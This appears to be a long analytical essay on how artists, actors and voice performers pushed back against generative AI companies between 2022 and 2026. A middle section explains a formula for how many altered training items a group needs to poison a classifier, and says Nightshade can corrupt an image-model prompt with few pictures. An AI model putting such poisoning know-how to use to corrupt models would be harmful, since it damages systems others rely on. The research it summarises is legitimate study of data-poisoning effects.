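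In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and within days people had turned huge numbers of family photographs into scenes that looked like films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI said it still refused to imitate individual living artists but allowed the broader styles of studios. This distinction is odd because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed its best-known films, was alive, so users could get much of what the rule forbade by naming the studio instead of him. The rule also did not protect the other animators whose drawing makes up a studio's style.

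OpenAI has replaced that generator since, so the March 2025 rule is only weak evidence of what ChatGPT refuses now.

### Withholding work

Some artists withdrew their pictures instead of asking companies to change. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, uses the term "data strike" for deleting or withholding one's work, and "data poisoning" for sharing misleading material that a company might train on. Fan fiction writers have used both tactics.

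The best measurement of a data strike comes from DeviantArt, which launched its own image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. The site had made every member's pictures available for AI training by default, and people who objected had to submit a form for human review. After an outcry, DeviantArt kept DreamUp but reversed the default. It did so within a day, according to AI Business' *DeviantArt Unveils AI Image Generation, Then Backtracks*, or two days by another account.

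Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied how artists' posting on DeviantArt changed after the launch. She collected the posts of artists the site had featured before 2021, excluding those who used AI themselves. The sample included 4,388 digital artists, whose dragons and fantasy scenes an image generator can easily imitate, and 559 craft artists, who make things such as jewellery and dolls by hand and have less to fear from image generators. Both groups had posted in similar patterns before the launch. Lin compared the changes in the two groups to remove the effect of anything that influenced both, such as a general loss of interest in the site. By this measure, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works a month up to the end of 2023. They had averaged 1.43 a month, so this is about one fewer picture every three or four months.

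The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 6% to 34%. Lin's alternative calculations give falls of 10% to 19%. She may also have missed the angriest artists, because some had deleted their accounts before she collected the data.

She then looked at 1,467 artists who also had a professional or business account on Instagram. Their posts on DeviantArt fell by 24% relative to the craft artists, while their posts on Instagram fell by 6%, which could easily be chance. If rival generators such as Midjourney, released a few months earlier, had simply discouraged people from drawing, posts should have dropped on both sites. Digital artists seem to have kept working but withheld more of their work from the site that had offended them. They did not hold back their best pictures in particular, probably because they still wanted people to see how good they were.

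It is harder to establish why the artists posted less. Lin (2025) found that viewers paid the digital artists' pictures as much attention as before, so she concluded that fear of future competition or anger was the likelier reason. Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, also posted less after a popular image generator came out, but *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators* found that their pictures had lost viewers' bookmarks, so they may just have been getting less out of posting. A company that sees only total uploads can't tell whether a fall is a protest, a precaution or a business decision.

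Two Chinese art sites offer a cleaner test of whether a company's attitude matters. Huang, Fu and Ghose, in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, found that creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. They argue that creators were reacting to what each policy implied about the site's commitment to human artists. The size of the effect is unsettled. A 2026 conference summary from the Marketing Science Institute gives a fall of more than 15% on the site that welcomed AI, while Lin cites 40% to 50% from an early draft. That draft also found that Lofter's artists did not return to their old habits after the site removed the generator. If that holds, apologizing after a launch may not restore artists' activity.

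Photographers behaved similarly. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study by Peukert, Staub and colleagues in which photographers cut their new uploads by 40% after a stock image site released 25,000 of their pictures for AI research.

Leaving a platform altogether is a bigger step. During the 2024 move from Instagram, Cara grew from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days, Plunkett reported. Meta continued its AI training. In November 2026 artists were again pulling back from Instagram and Facebook, over AI imitations of their work and Meta's proposed new terms of service. The headline of CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) is stronger than its text, which describes some artists who had considered leaving, some who had paused posting and some who had turned to sites such as Patreon and Substack.

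That month artists were also closing their shops on Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, because of its new terms on AI training. Independent animators sell prints and stickers there between jobs. Lang (2026) pointed out in *Artists Leave Etsy In Droves Over New AI Training Terms* that closing a shop means losing years of reviews and the holiday sales. Few of the people who posted a "No AI" sign in 2022 risked a comparable loss.

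### How much data a group needs

None of these withdrawals was likely to make a model noticeably worse, since removing 3% of the training pictures leaves 97%. But a group can have far more influence by changing its data than by removing it, and *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how much.

Their model has a firm that trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels to items. A fraction α of the people who supply the data form a group. If P₀ is the ordinary data and P* is the data after the group has altered it, the firm trains on the mixture

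P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

In the simplest strategy, members add a distinctive mark to their items and give them all the same label. They succeed if the classifier later gives that label to new items with the mark. For a firm whose classifier fits its data perfectly, the success rate S is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) ÷ α] × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary items that already carry the mark, and Δ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly those items favour some other label. The classifier gives a marked item the label that was most common among marked items in training. The group's marked items all have the same label, while outsiders' items affect the result only if they happen to carry the mark. If the mark is rare, few items count against the group's label.

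Rearranging gives the size that guarantees a target success rate:

α = Δξ ÷ (Δξ + 1 − S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gallery site trains a classifier on 10 million pictures to sort human work from AI work. A group of illustrators wants the classifier to label pictures with the group's watermark as human-made 90% of the time, and assumes the worst case, Δ = 1. If one ordinary picture in 1,000 already has something like the watermark, the group needs to supply 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%, of the data, roughly 100,000 pictures. If only one in 100,000 has it, about 1,000 pictures are enough, so choosing the rarer mark helps the group as much as recruiting a hundred times more members.

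Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group could influence a language model by altering some of its training data. They trained the model on almost 30,000 résumés from a site for freelancers to tag each with skills from a list of ten. When group members could change both their résumés and the labels, they got almost perfect results with fewer than 100 altered résumés. When they could change only the résumés, they needed a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence.

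The formula does not apply directly to the illustrators, because it covers classifiers, which produce labels rather than pictures, and has no term for work that people withhold. The nearest equivalent for image generators is Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool that alters pictures in ways people can hardly see, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing about a particular word. Its developers needed fewer than 100 altered pictures to corrupt one prompt in a version of Stable Diffusion. As with the résumés, a small number works because the altered pictures compete only with other pictures for that word, and a company can discard any it detects.

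Like artists, people who sell AI imitations can alter data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), what a group achieves depends on the sizes of the other groups and how much the groups' aims agree.

### What illustrators got

| Company | What it conceded | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| ArtStation | An optional tag in 2022; the tag on by default, with crawler blocking, in 2026 | AI-generated art on the site |
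| DeviantArt | Training permission off by default, within two days | DreamUp |
| Stability AI | Opt-outs for Stable Diffusion 3 | Earlier models, and opt-out as the rule |
| OpenAI | Refusal of living artists' styles; an opt-out form | Studio styles, and training without prior consent |

Companies were most willing to change settings and future models, which required little of them. None of the concessions in the table included payment for past training or removed a picture from an existing model. The concessions also did little to prevent illustrators from being replaced, because a generator that was never trained on a particular artist's work can still produce a book cover.

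The list is also a biased sample. Companies announce a changed default and reporters write about it, but a company that shelves an image tool because it expects a protest has no reason to tell anyone. Small protests that got no answer also leave few records. A count of concessions could therefore make protest look more or less effective than it is. The count also doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on paintings that an artist registered in early 2023.

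## Performers' likenesses in video and image tools

An actor who sees a fake video of himself knows at once that someone has copied him, whereas an illustrator can seldom prove that a company trained a model on her paintings. Performers have therefore complained within days of a launch, and companies have often replied within days.

Film studios have usually complained alongside performers, but on different legal grounds. A studio normally holds the copyright in a character such as Darth Vader and can sue people who copy him. Actors have no copyright in their own faces and depend on other laws, which in the United States vary by state. California's governor signed a bill in 2024 that requires performers' consent for digital replicas, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, but no equivalent federal law existed when the first of these disputes began.

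### OpenAI's Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with matching speech and sound, along with an invitation-only app for making and sharing ten-second clips. OpenAI set opposite defaults for characters and for real people.

Copyrighted characters were available in Sora 2 unless their owners opted out. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reported that OpenAI would not accept a single request covering all of a studio's works, and that owners would have to report the violations they found.

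OpenAI's Sora app required real people to opt in before they could appear in videos. They did this by recording a "cameo", following a series of instructions to prove who they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They then chose who else could use it. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that people who made cameos could see every video containing their likeness, including other users' drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI also said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not made a cameo.

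Those measures did not always work. One early clip showed Michael Jackson taking a selfie with Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, who had not agreed to appear. OpenAI has not said how such clips got through, but its two defaults were bound to conflict, because a character in a live-action series has an actor's face. A user who asked for the chemistry teacher from *Breaking Bad* would be requesting both a character, which one rule allowed by default, and Cranston's face, which the other rule prohibited.

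Hollywood's objections started before the launch. OpenAI told studios about the opt-out rule only the week before, partly because it feared leaks, according to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*. Two anonymous sources told Lee and Masunaga (2025), in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*, that OpenAI had said actors would be included unless they opted out, which OpenAI disputes. An agency executive told Cho (2025), in *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood*, that OpenAI had promised some agencies an opt-in for both likenesses and characters and had told others the opposite, which the agencies discovered by comparing notes.

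OpenAI's written rules on launch day support its account of the policy, but they don't show what it told the agencies a week earlier. According to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*, the agency WME reportedly heard first that its clients would have to opt out individually, and later that OpenAI would not use their likenesses without permission. That would be equally consistent with a late change of plan and an attempt to mislead.

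WME, whose clients include Oprah Winfrey, told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out. United Talent Agency (UTA) called the use of clients' work and likenesses without consent, credit or pay "exploitation, not innovation". CAA called control, permission and compensation a "fundamental right", as quoted in eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*. SAG-AFTRA's leaders also objected to the opt-out rule for copyright, which mainly concerned the studios' property, because actors' pay depends on what the studios can earn from it.

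The agencies had not sued when The A.V. Club's article appeared. OpenAI still had reason to expect legal trouble, since Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued two other AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax, over copyright.

The opt-out rule for characters lasted three days. On 3 October Newcomer published an interview in which Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, defended opt-out as creative freedom for users and said OpenAI had to keep up with its competitors. A few hours later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced in *Sora update #1* that owners would get controls "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He also planned to share revenue with owners who let people use their characters. He gave no date beyond "soon", and warned that some videos that should be blocked would still get through.

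The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, demanded "immediate and decisive action" on 6 October, too late to have prompted Altman's announcement. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), the MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, complained that OpenAI had only promised a change and said that preventing infringement was the company's job, not the copyright owners'.

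The dispute over real people took longer. Cranston took his complaint to SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October, 20 days after the launch, the union, OpenAI, Cranston, CAA, UTA and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints it. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to deal with complaints quickly. All the parties backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorized digital replicas. They also agreed that opt-in had been OpenAI's policy "from the start", although CAA and UTA agents were among those who had accused the company of misleading them. However, the parties negotiated the text, and "the start" may mean launch day.

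The statement therefore left OpenAI's written rule unchanged. OpenAI promised to enforce it better, but the parties set no test of whether it had done so and gave the union no right to check. They did not mention training data or announce any payment to performers.

Consent was harder to arrange for dead people because they cannot record a cameo. Users had made videos of Robin Williams, and his daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending them to her. OpenAI took down videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. Many other dead people have nobody to watch for such videos and object to them.

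The objectors told OpenAI little about the characters that it didn't already know. Altman wrote that the company had discussed the question at length before the launch, and its general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that it had consulted rights holders beforehand (*OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, 2025). The studios' anger may have changed OpenAI's estimate of the legal risk. But the agencies knew more about how opting out worked in practice. They said there was no formal way to do it, only a slow link for reporting violations one at a time.

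Cranston's complaint was more informative. OpenAI believed, or at least said, that it blocked public figures, and he reported a specific failure that anyone could check by watching the clip. OpenAI could have found the problem before launch by asking its model for a few famous actors, so his complaint revealed a gap in its testing as well as in its filter.

### The Disney licence and Sora's closure

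Some legal experts told Lee and Masunaga that Hollywood's strong reaction might be a way to push OpenAI to buy licences. Two months later, in December 2025, Disney announced that it would license more than 200 animated, masked and creature characters for use in Sora for three years. It would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants to buy more shares.

The agreement excluded actors' likenesses and voices. Users could have asked for Darth Vader, who wears a mask, or an illustrated Iron Man, but the licence did not cover the face of the actor who played Iron Man. The exclusion respected the opt-in rule for performers, and it also meant they earned no new licensing income from the deal. Disney's announcement did not mention any payment to the animators who drew the characters.

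OpenAI never completed the deal with Disney. It announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, less than six months after launching the app. The app shut on 26 April, and outside developers were due to lose access on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*).

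OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing power, and that the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Downloads of the app had fallen by then. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (2026) gives estimates from the analytics company Appfigures of 3.2 million downloads in November 2025, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. The widely quoted 45% fall is from December to January, and the fall from the November peak was more than 60%.

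The Wall Street Journal found that Sora was costing about $1 million a day and that its users had fallen from about a million to 500,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Among the reasons for closing Sora, the newspaper also listed copyright problems and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would damage the company's brand, but it gave most weight to competition from Anthropic in coding and business products. Hollywood's objections may have contributed to the closure, but it would be wrong to call the closure a concession to Hollywood.

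OpenAI had been relaxing one of its rules on likenesses. At launch, users could not make videos from photos that included people. The day before it announced the closure, OpenAI said in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could now upload such photos if they declared that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos and still blocked public figures who had not made a cameo. But for a private person, who has no agent or union, consent now depended on the word of whoever uploaded the photo.

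### ByteDance's Seedance 2.0

A reviewer warned about ByteDance's video model before Hollywood had commented on it. The company opened a test version of Seedance 2.0 to users of Jimeng, its Chinese AI platform, on 7 February 2026. On 9 February Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, posted a video about the model. Sixth Tone reported that the model had produced speech in almost exactly his voice from a single photo of his face. It had also recreated his office and generated a view of him from behind.

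A photo doesn't contain a voice, so the model had presumably learned Pan's from his published videos. By Tuesday ByteDance had suspended the feature, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). ByteDance knew what it had trained the model on, but may well not have known that a photo of someone would be enough to reproduce their voice. Pan acted alone and had no contract to defend, so this was not organized backlash. He called the results "terrifying", but he was also impressed and predicted that AI would soon replace traditional filmmaking.

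ByteDance went ahead with the official launch of Seedance 2.0 on 12 February. Users quickly posted videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob, and the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted an AI-generated fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. The MPA accused ByteDance of operating "without meaningful safeguards against infringement", as quoted in Fortune's *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (2026). On 13 February SAG-AFTRA said it stood "with the studios", its opponents in that year's contract talks, and condemned the use of its members' voices and likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns 'Unacceptable' Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*.

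This time the studios made formal legal threats. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of a "virtual smash-and-grab" of Disney's property, as quoted by Screen Daily. Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters too. On 20 February the MPA sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, giving ByteDance until 27 February to list the steps it had taken, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

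Within four days of the launch, ByteDance had promised safeguards. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026) reported on 16 February that the company was rushing to block famous characters and fake videos of celebrities. The timeline accompanying Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) is AI-generated, so it needs some caution. According to the timeline, ByteDance temporarily blocked all realistic human faces and protected characters on 15 February, and Japan's government asked the company for adjustments later that month.

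If the timeline is right, the block on faces was much broader than SAG-AFTRA's complaint required. The union wanted ByteDance to stop copying its members without consent, but a ban on realistic faces also stops people from making videos with invented characters or their own faces.

The larger change took about a month. On 15 March CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) reported that the company had postponed the model's worldwide release while engineers added safeguards. Sources close to ByteDance confirmed the pause to Caixin the next day, but the company had made no announcement, so its reasons are known only second-hand. In a letter published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* (2026), two US senators called the company's promises a "delay tactic" and told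 it to shut the model down.

ByteDance never withdrew Seedance 2.0 in China, where its cloud business had published prices for it on 4 March. The company later added the model to CapCut, its video-editing app, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, which also reported that Seedance ranked first and second on two leaderboards based on blind votes. People who had seen the clip of Cruise and Pitt fighting could test the promised blocks by asking the model to generate the fight again.

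Blocks of this kind would not address the fear that Rhett Reese, a co-writer of the *Deadpool* films, expressed after watching that clip: "It's likely over for us." A model that blocks Tom Cruise's likeness can still generate a convincing fight between two men who don't exist. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, had already alarmed SAG-AFTRA's members during the dispute over Sora.

ByteDance learned from the studios' letters that they were ready to act together, and probably to sue. The letters contained little that was new to the company about its model. Its staff could have tested before the launch whether the model would generate Spider-Man, and they knew better than Disney whether the training data included a "pirated library" of characters.

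### Meta's Muse Image

Meta could have learned from both of these disputes before it launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026. OpenAI had required performers to record a cameo before anyone could use their faces. Meta instead let users of the Meta AI app type the name of any adult's public Instagram account and use that person's pictures in a new image. Account holders who objected had to opt out in their settings.

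Meta also did less than OpenAI to let people know what others were making with their likenesses. Sora users could see every video that contained their cameo, while Instagram users got no notice, as both Axios and Fstoppers' *Missed the Mark* reported. Someone who heard about the feature could have opted out, but would not have known how many images of them already existed.

The actor Hannah Einbinder criticized the feature on Instagram and urged people to turn it off. CAA called for consent to be the default, and on 9 July SAG-AFTRA published instructions for opting out. Campaigners with no stake in actors' pay also objected. Foxglove, a British group that campaigns on technology and justice, called the feature an "obvious recipe for disaster" and pointed to the harm AI-altered images had already caused.

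Meta at first defended the feature, saying it had built in "strong controls and safety guardrails from day one". Alexandr Wang, who runs the lab that made it, told Axios that Meta was receiving a lot of feedback and thinking about what to do next. Meta had removed the feature by the afternoon of 10 July, three days after the launch and one day after SAG-AFTRA's post. The union's public response had been a condemnation and a set of instructions, with no cease-and-desist letter like those the studios sent to ByteDance. The lawsuits Meta faced over its use of data and creators' work predated Muse Image.

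SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision as "the responsible thing to do", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta kept the generator and continued to train AI on public posts. Muse Image also accepts photos as input, so unless Meta blocks this, someone can still save a stranger's picture from Instagram and upload it. The withdrawal may therefore have removed only the easiest way to make AI images from a stranger's photos.

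Meta can hardly have been surprised that actors wanted an opt-in, since SAG-AFTRA had demanded one from OpenAI nine months before. The company had also thought about consent, since it excluded children and offered a setting. The union's more useful claim was that Meta had badly misjudged "public sentiment". An actors' union is not an obvious authority on what the public thinks, but Meta could check the claim by counting how many people outside the profession followed the union's instructions. A large number would have been evidence beyond the union's own statement.

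## Voice actors and translators against synthetic dubbing and machine translation

In January 2026, many of the German dubbing actors who work for Netflix through the studios it hires stopped working because of a new contract clause on AI training. The performers who objected to Sora 2 and Muse Image could not withhold their labour in this way because they did not work for OpenAI or Meta.

The German voice actors had some reason to think Netflix needed them. German studios try to give a foreign star the same German voice in every film, and viewers get attached to it. In an interview summarized in heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*, the voice actress Ranja Bonalana recalled that Netflix had not wanted to dub at all when it entered the German market, but that plan failed. However, the actors could only hold up titles whose dubbing Netflix orders itself, because the films it buys often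 arrive with a German soundtrack.

### The clause

A dubbing actor signs a contract with the studio, which passes the rights to Netflix under an "assignment of rights" agreement (AOR). In the 2026 version, the actor gives any consent Netflix needs to use the recordings to work with "powerful AI systems", optimize them and improve their quality. Netflix gets the rights for at least 50 years and pays nothing extra, according to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*.

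The opposition came from the Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), an association of professional voice actors with fewer than 700 members. It wanted consent to AI training to be voluntary, so that an actor who refused would still get work, but it did not ask Netflix to give up the training. In a statement quoted in Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing*, VDS credited Netflix with being the first streaming service to put AI in its contracts "rather than sweeping it under the rug".

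Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) described the boycott as grassroots. In February, Anime Corner's *Netflix Warns Dub Voice Actors Against Boycott Over New AI Training Clause* noted that the number of participants was unknown. VDS later estimated that two-thirds of voice actors were refusing to sign, but Schock's *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (2026) pointed out that nobody had independently verified this estimate.

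VDS complained that Netflix had ignored its offers to negotiate. Once the boycott became public, Netflix wrote to the association, called its concerns a "misunderstanding" of how the company meant to use the recordings, and proposed an informal discussion. The association's chair, Anna-Sophia Lumpe, told reporters that the letter ended by promising to show titles with German subtitles if the boycott continued (The Express Tribune, 2026). Switching to subtitles would have hurt Netflix too, since it had already learned that Germans want dubbing.

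### What the actors' union had already agreed

Netflix could answer that it had consulted actors before it changed the contract. In 2025 it had negotiated AI terms with the Bundesverband Schauspiel (BFFS), an actors' union with more than 4,300 members, and had promised to put them into the AOR. BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025) sets out what needs an actor's separate and express consent:

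| What Netflix does with a recording | Does it need separate consent? |
|---|---|
| Reduces noise, changes pitch or timing, or fits the recording to lip movements | No |
| Edits it so that the dialogue changes substantially | Yes, unless sale in a particular market requires the change |
| Imitates the actor's recognizable voice in a role the actor was not hired for | Yes |
| Uses it to generate a voice that belongs to nobody, for such a role | Yes |
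| Uses it to run, optimize and improve Netflix's AI systems | No, the actor agrees by signing |

The training clause in the last row is almost identical to the one VDS members refused to sign in 2026. BFFS had accepted the clause in exchange for the protections in the rows above, and the agreement ends with a clarification that the clause does not affect those protections.

The two organizations disagree about how well this works, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose Netflix trains a model on recordings by 500 actors, and the model generates a voice for a night porter that sounds like none of them. Netflix needs consent from all 500 if training on a recording counts as using it to generate the voice; otherwise, the actors already agreed to everything by signing. The clarification favours the actors, but the agreement does not expressly settle the point, and none of the 500 would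 hear anything in the porter's voice that might lead them to ask.

### Two legal opinions

VDS commissioned an opinion from the law firm Spirit Legal, which advised actors on 9 February not to sign. BFFS asked Artur-Axel Wandtke, an emeritus professor of copyright law at Humboldt University in Berlin, to review that opinion. Seven weeks later, Wandtke (2026) rejected most of it in *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal*.

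Spirit Legal argued that the training clause was invalid because it did not define a clear type of use. Wandtke replied that German copyright law has no such requirement. Courts interpret unclear clauses, and in case of doubt the actor has granted only the rights that the contract's purpose requires. He also cited a case that BFFS's predecessor had brought over dubbing actors' contracts, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a clause is not invalid merely because it grants more rights than the contract needs. But Wandtke accepted that AI training is one of the clause's purposes, so both sides read it as permission to train and disagree about its limits and validity.

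On data protection, Spirit Legal objected that actors must accept or reject the contract as a whole, and that the right to withdraw consent is worthless because a voice can't be fully removed from a system trained on it. Wandtke agreed that a voice can be biometric data, which EU law protects more strictly, but he thought the strict rules apply only if the system is meant to identify people, whereas a dubbing system normally plays a role. VDS's main complaint remains largely unanswered, because none of the 19 propositions Wandtke reviewed addresses whether consent is free when an actor who refuses loses the job.

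Spirit Legal also warned that anyone who signed would have to challenge each clause in court at their own expense. Wandtke pointed out that an invalid clause has no legal effect from the start and that unions often pay for test cases. Both are right, since an actor may still need a court ruling before Netflix accepts that a clause is void. Spirit Legal had also criticized a clause that sent disputes to confidential arbitration, but Wandtke reported that it had been out of use since an understanding of 21 January 2026. The boycott was about three weeks old by then and may have contributed to the change, though nothing shows that it did.

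Neither opinion is neutral. VDS members objected that Wandtke sat on BFFS's advisory board, and BFFS told heise online that the board takes no instructions and that he had no part in the talks with Netflix. More importantly, Wandtke examined Spirit Legal's reasoning and expressly did not assess the whole contract, so his criticism of that reasoning does not establish that the contract is lawful.

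The lawyers also disagreed about Netflix's motives. Spirit Legal cited a Netflix patent application as evidence that the company wanted to replace dubbing actors. Wandtke found that the application covers a method of altering on-screen faces and lips to match a soundtrack, and does not generate voices. Netflix has told the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that it does not plan to automate voices without explicit consent. Fontana (2026), in *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, asked why Netflix then needs a general permission to train for free. One possible answer is that even a lip-matching system needs German speech to learn from, but Netflix could limit the clause to that use.

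### A divided profession

BFFS publicly opposed the boycott. It argued that a dubious legal opinion was putting pressure on insecure actors, who would lose roles, fees and follow-up payments if they refused to sign. Marcus Off, who dubs Johnny Depp, backed the union and credited it with the only AI rules that actors had with Netflix, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*. The dubbing directors' union sided with Netflix too. Till Völger, a BFFS board member, said the advance of AI could not be stopped and that what mattered was for each actor to keep control of their voice.

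The membership figures do not show which organization represents dubbing actors. BFFS represents actors in general, so some of its 4,300 members may never have dubbed a film, while VDS represents only people who do voice work professionally. Both also have a position to defend, because BFFS negotiated the disputed wording and VDS had publicly advised its members to refuse it.

The boycotters gave up paid work, often a part they had played for years, over a clause that did not reduce their current pay. Netflix could infer that they cared a great deal about control over their recordings, but not that the whole profession did, because other actors were signing.

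Replacement actors also weakened the boycott. In the animated series *Stranger Things: Tales From '85*, Netflix replaced Peter Flechtner and Carlotta Pahl, the German voices of Hopper and Eleven. Viewers complained under the trailer on YouTube, and the series' credits did not name the German cast. Then, in *Lupin*, Omar Sy lost his usual German voice, Sascha Rotermund, because Rotermund would not sign. In November, *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reported that Netflix had also changed German voices in *The Diplomat*. TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix* similarly reports that Natascha Geisler was Jennifer Lopez's German voice until Geisler refused to sign an AI clause.

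According to Schock, several Netflix productions came out without German audio, so the company partly carried out its threat about subtitles. But recasting served Netflix better, because the audience still got a dub and the boycotters lost their parts to colleagues. In the American video game strike, the union told its members to stay on strike, whereas the largest German actors' union told actors to work.

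### Regulators, a lawsuit and a pay deal

On 3 September 2026 VDS asked the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market position. It also supported several voice actors who had complained to Berlin's data protection authority (Hesse, 2026, *Netflix unter Druck*). Netflix said the complaint "lacked merit" (Crofts, 2026, *Netflix faces German complaints over AI voice training*).

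It is unclear how much dubbing actors depend on Netflix, which is a difficulty for the competition complaint. Fontana reported in February that Netflix was the only major studio to insist on such a clause. If so, actors could work for others. The data protection complaint addresses the dispute more directly, because the authority can consider whether consent is voluntary if an actor cannot work without giving it.

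In early November Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa and Mahershala Ali, announced that he would sue Netflix. The company had sent him a disclosure about the data it held on him, and according to VDS, the disclosure showed that Netflix had trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge or consent. The civil rights organization Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte is supporting the case and planned to file it by the end of 2026, according to a dpa report on BÖRSE ONLINE. Netflix did not comment on the planned lawsuit but said its use of AI was lawful.

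If Klemm is right, refusing to sign in 2026 protected only actors' new recordings, and Netflix was using the clause to seek permission for something it was already doing. The boycott can show how strongly actors object to training, but his disclosure is better evidence of whether it happened, because only Netflix's own records can show that. Wandtke had argued that actors could use data protection law to trace what happened to their recordings, and Klemm's case supports his argument.

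Two weeks after Klemm's announcement, BFFS and Netflix agreed on better pay. From January 2027, the annual pot for follow-up payments to voice actors in successful titles will rise from €475,000 to €750,000, according to figures from the trade news service DWDL that Schock cites. Voice actors in the 15 most successful series will share 82.5% of it, and those in the 15 most successful films will share the rest. Netflix will also pay pension contributions for the dubbing it commissions.

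These sums are small for each person. The cast of the most successful series would share about €71,000, so a cast of 40 splitting it equally would get €1,775 each. The deal did not change the training clause that VDS objects to. People who refuse to sign get no Netflix work and so none of the new money, which means the deal rewards signing and may make the boycott harder to sustain. BFFS did have good reasons of its own to want higher pay and pensions for its members.

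### Amazon's AI-voiced anime

Amazon retreated much faster when it used AI voices in place of actors. In March 2025 it began a trial of AI-aided dubbing on Prime Video, for films and series that it said would not otherwise have been dubbed. In late November viewers found English dubs labelled as an AI beta on several anime, including *Banana Fish*, *Vinland Saga* and *No Game, No Life Zero*.

Fans shared clips of flat, oddly timed delivery in emotional scenes. Daman Mills, who voices anime characters in English, considered the dubs an insult to performers, and the National Association of Voice Actors, an American trade group, also criticized them. The complaint about jobs was strongest for *Banana Fish*, which had no English dub, so a human one would have given actors new work. *Vinland Saga* and *No Game, No Life Zero* already had human English dubs, so Amazon's reason for the trial did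 not apply to them.

Amazon removed the English AI dubs within days but at first left up some in Latin American Spanish, even though Spanish-speaking viewers had as much reason to want decent acting.

The complaint about quality was stronger evidence of harm to the public than the complaint about jobs. Anyone could check it by listening for ten seconds, and the fans who made it had no wages at stake and would have gained from more dubs. But it concerned particular soundtracks made with 2025 technology. If AI acting becomes convincing, fans may stop complaining while voice actors lose just as much work.

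### Harlequin France and post-editing

Readers cannot check a translation as easily, because many of them cannot read the original. In December 2025 the French literary translators' association, ATLF, and En chair et en os ("In flesh and bone"), a collective that campaigns for human translation, protested that Harlequin France was ending its work with dozens of translators. Harlequin, a romance publisher owned by HarperCollins, was turning to Fluent Planet, an agency that would use machine translation and pay freelancers to correct the result.

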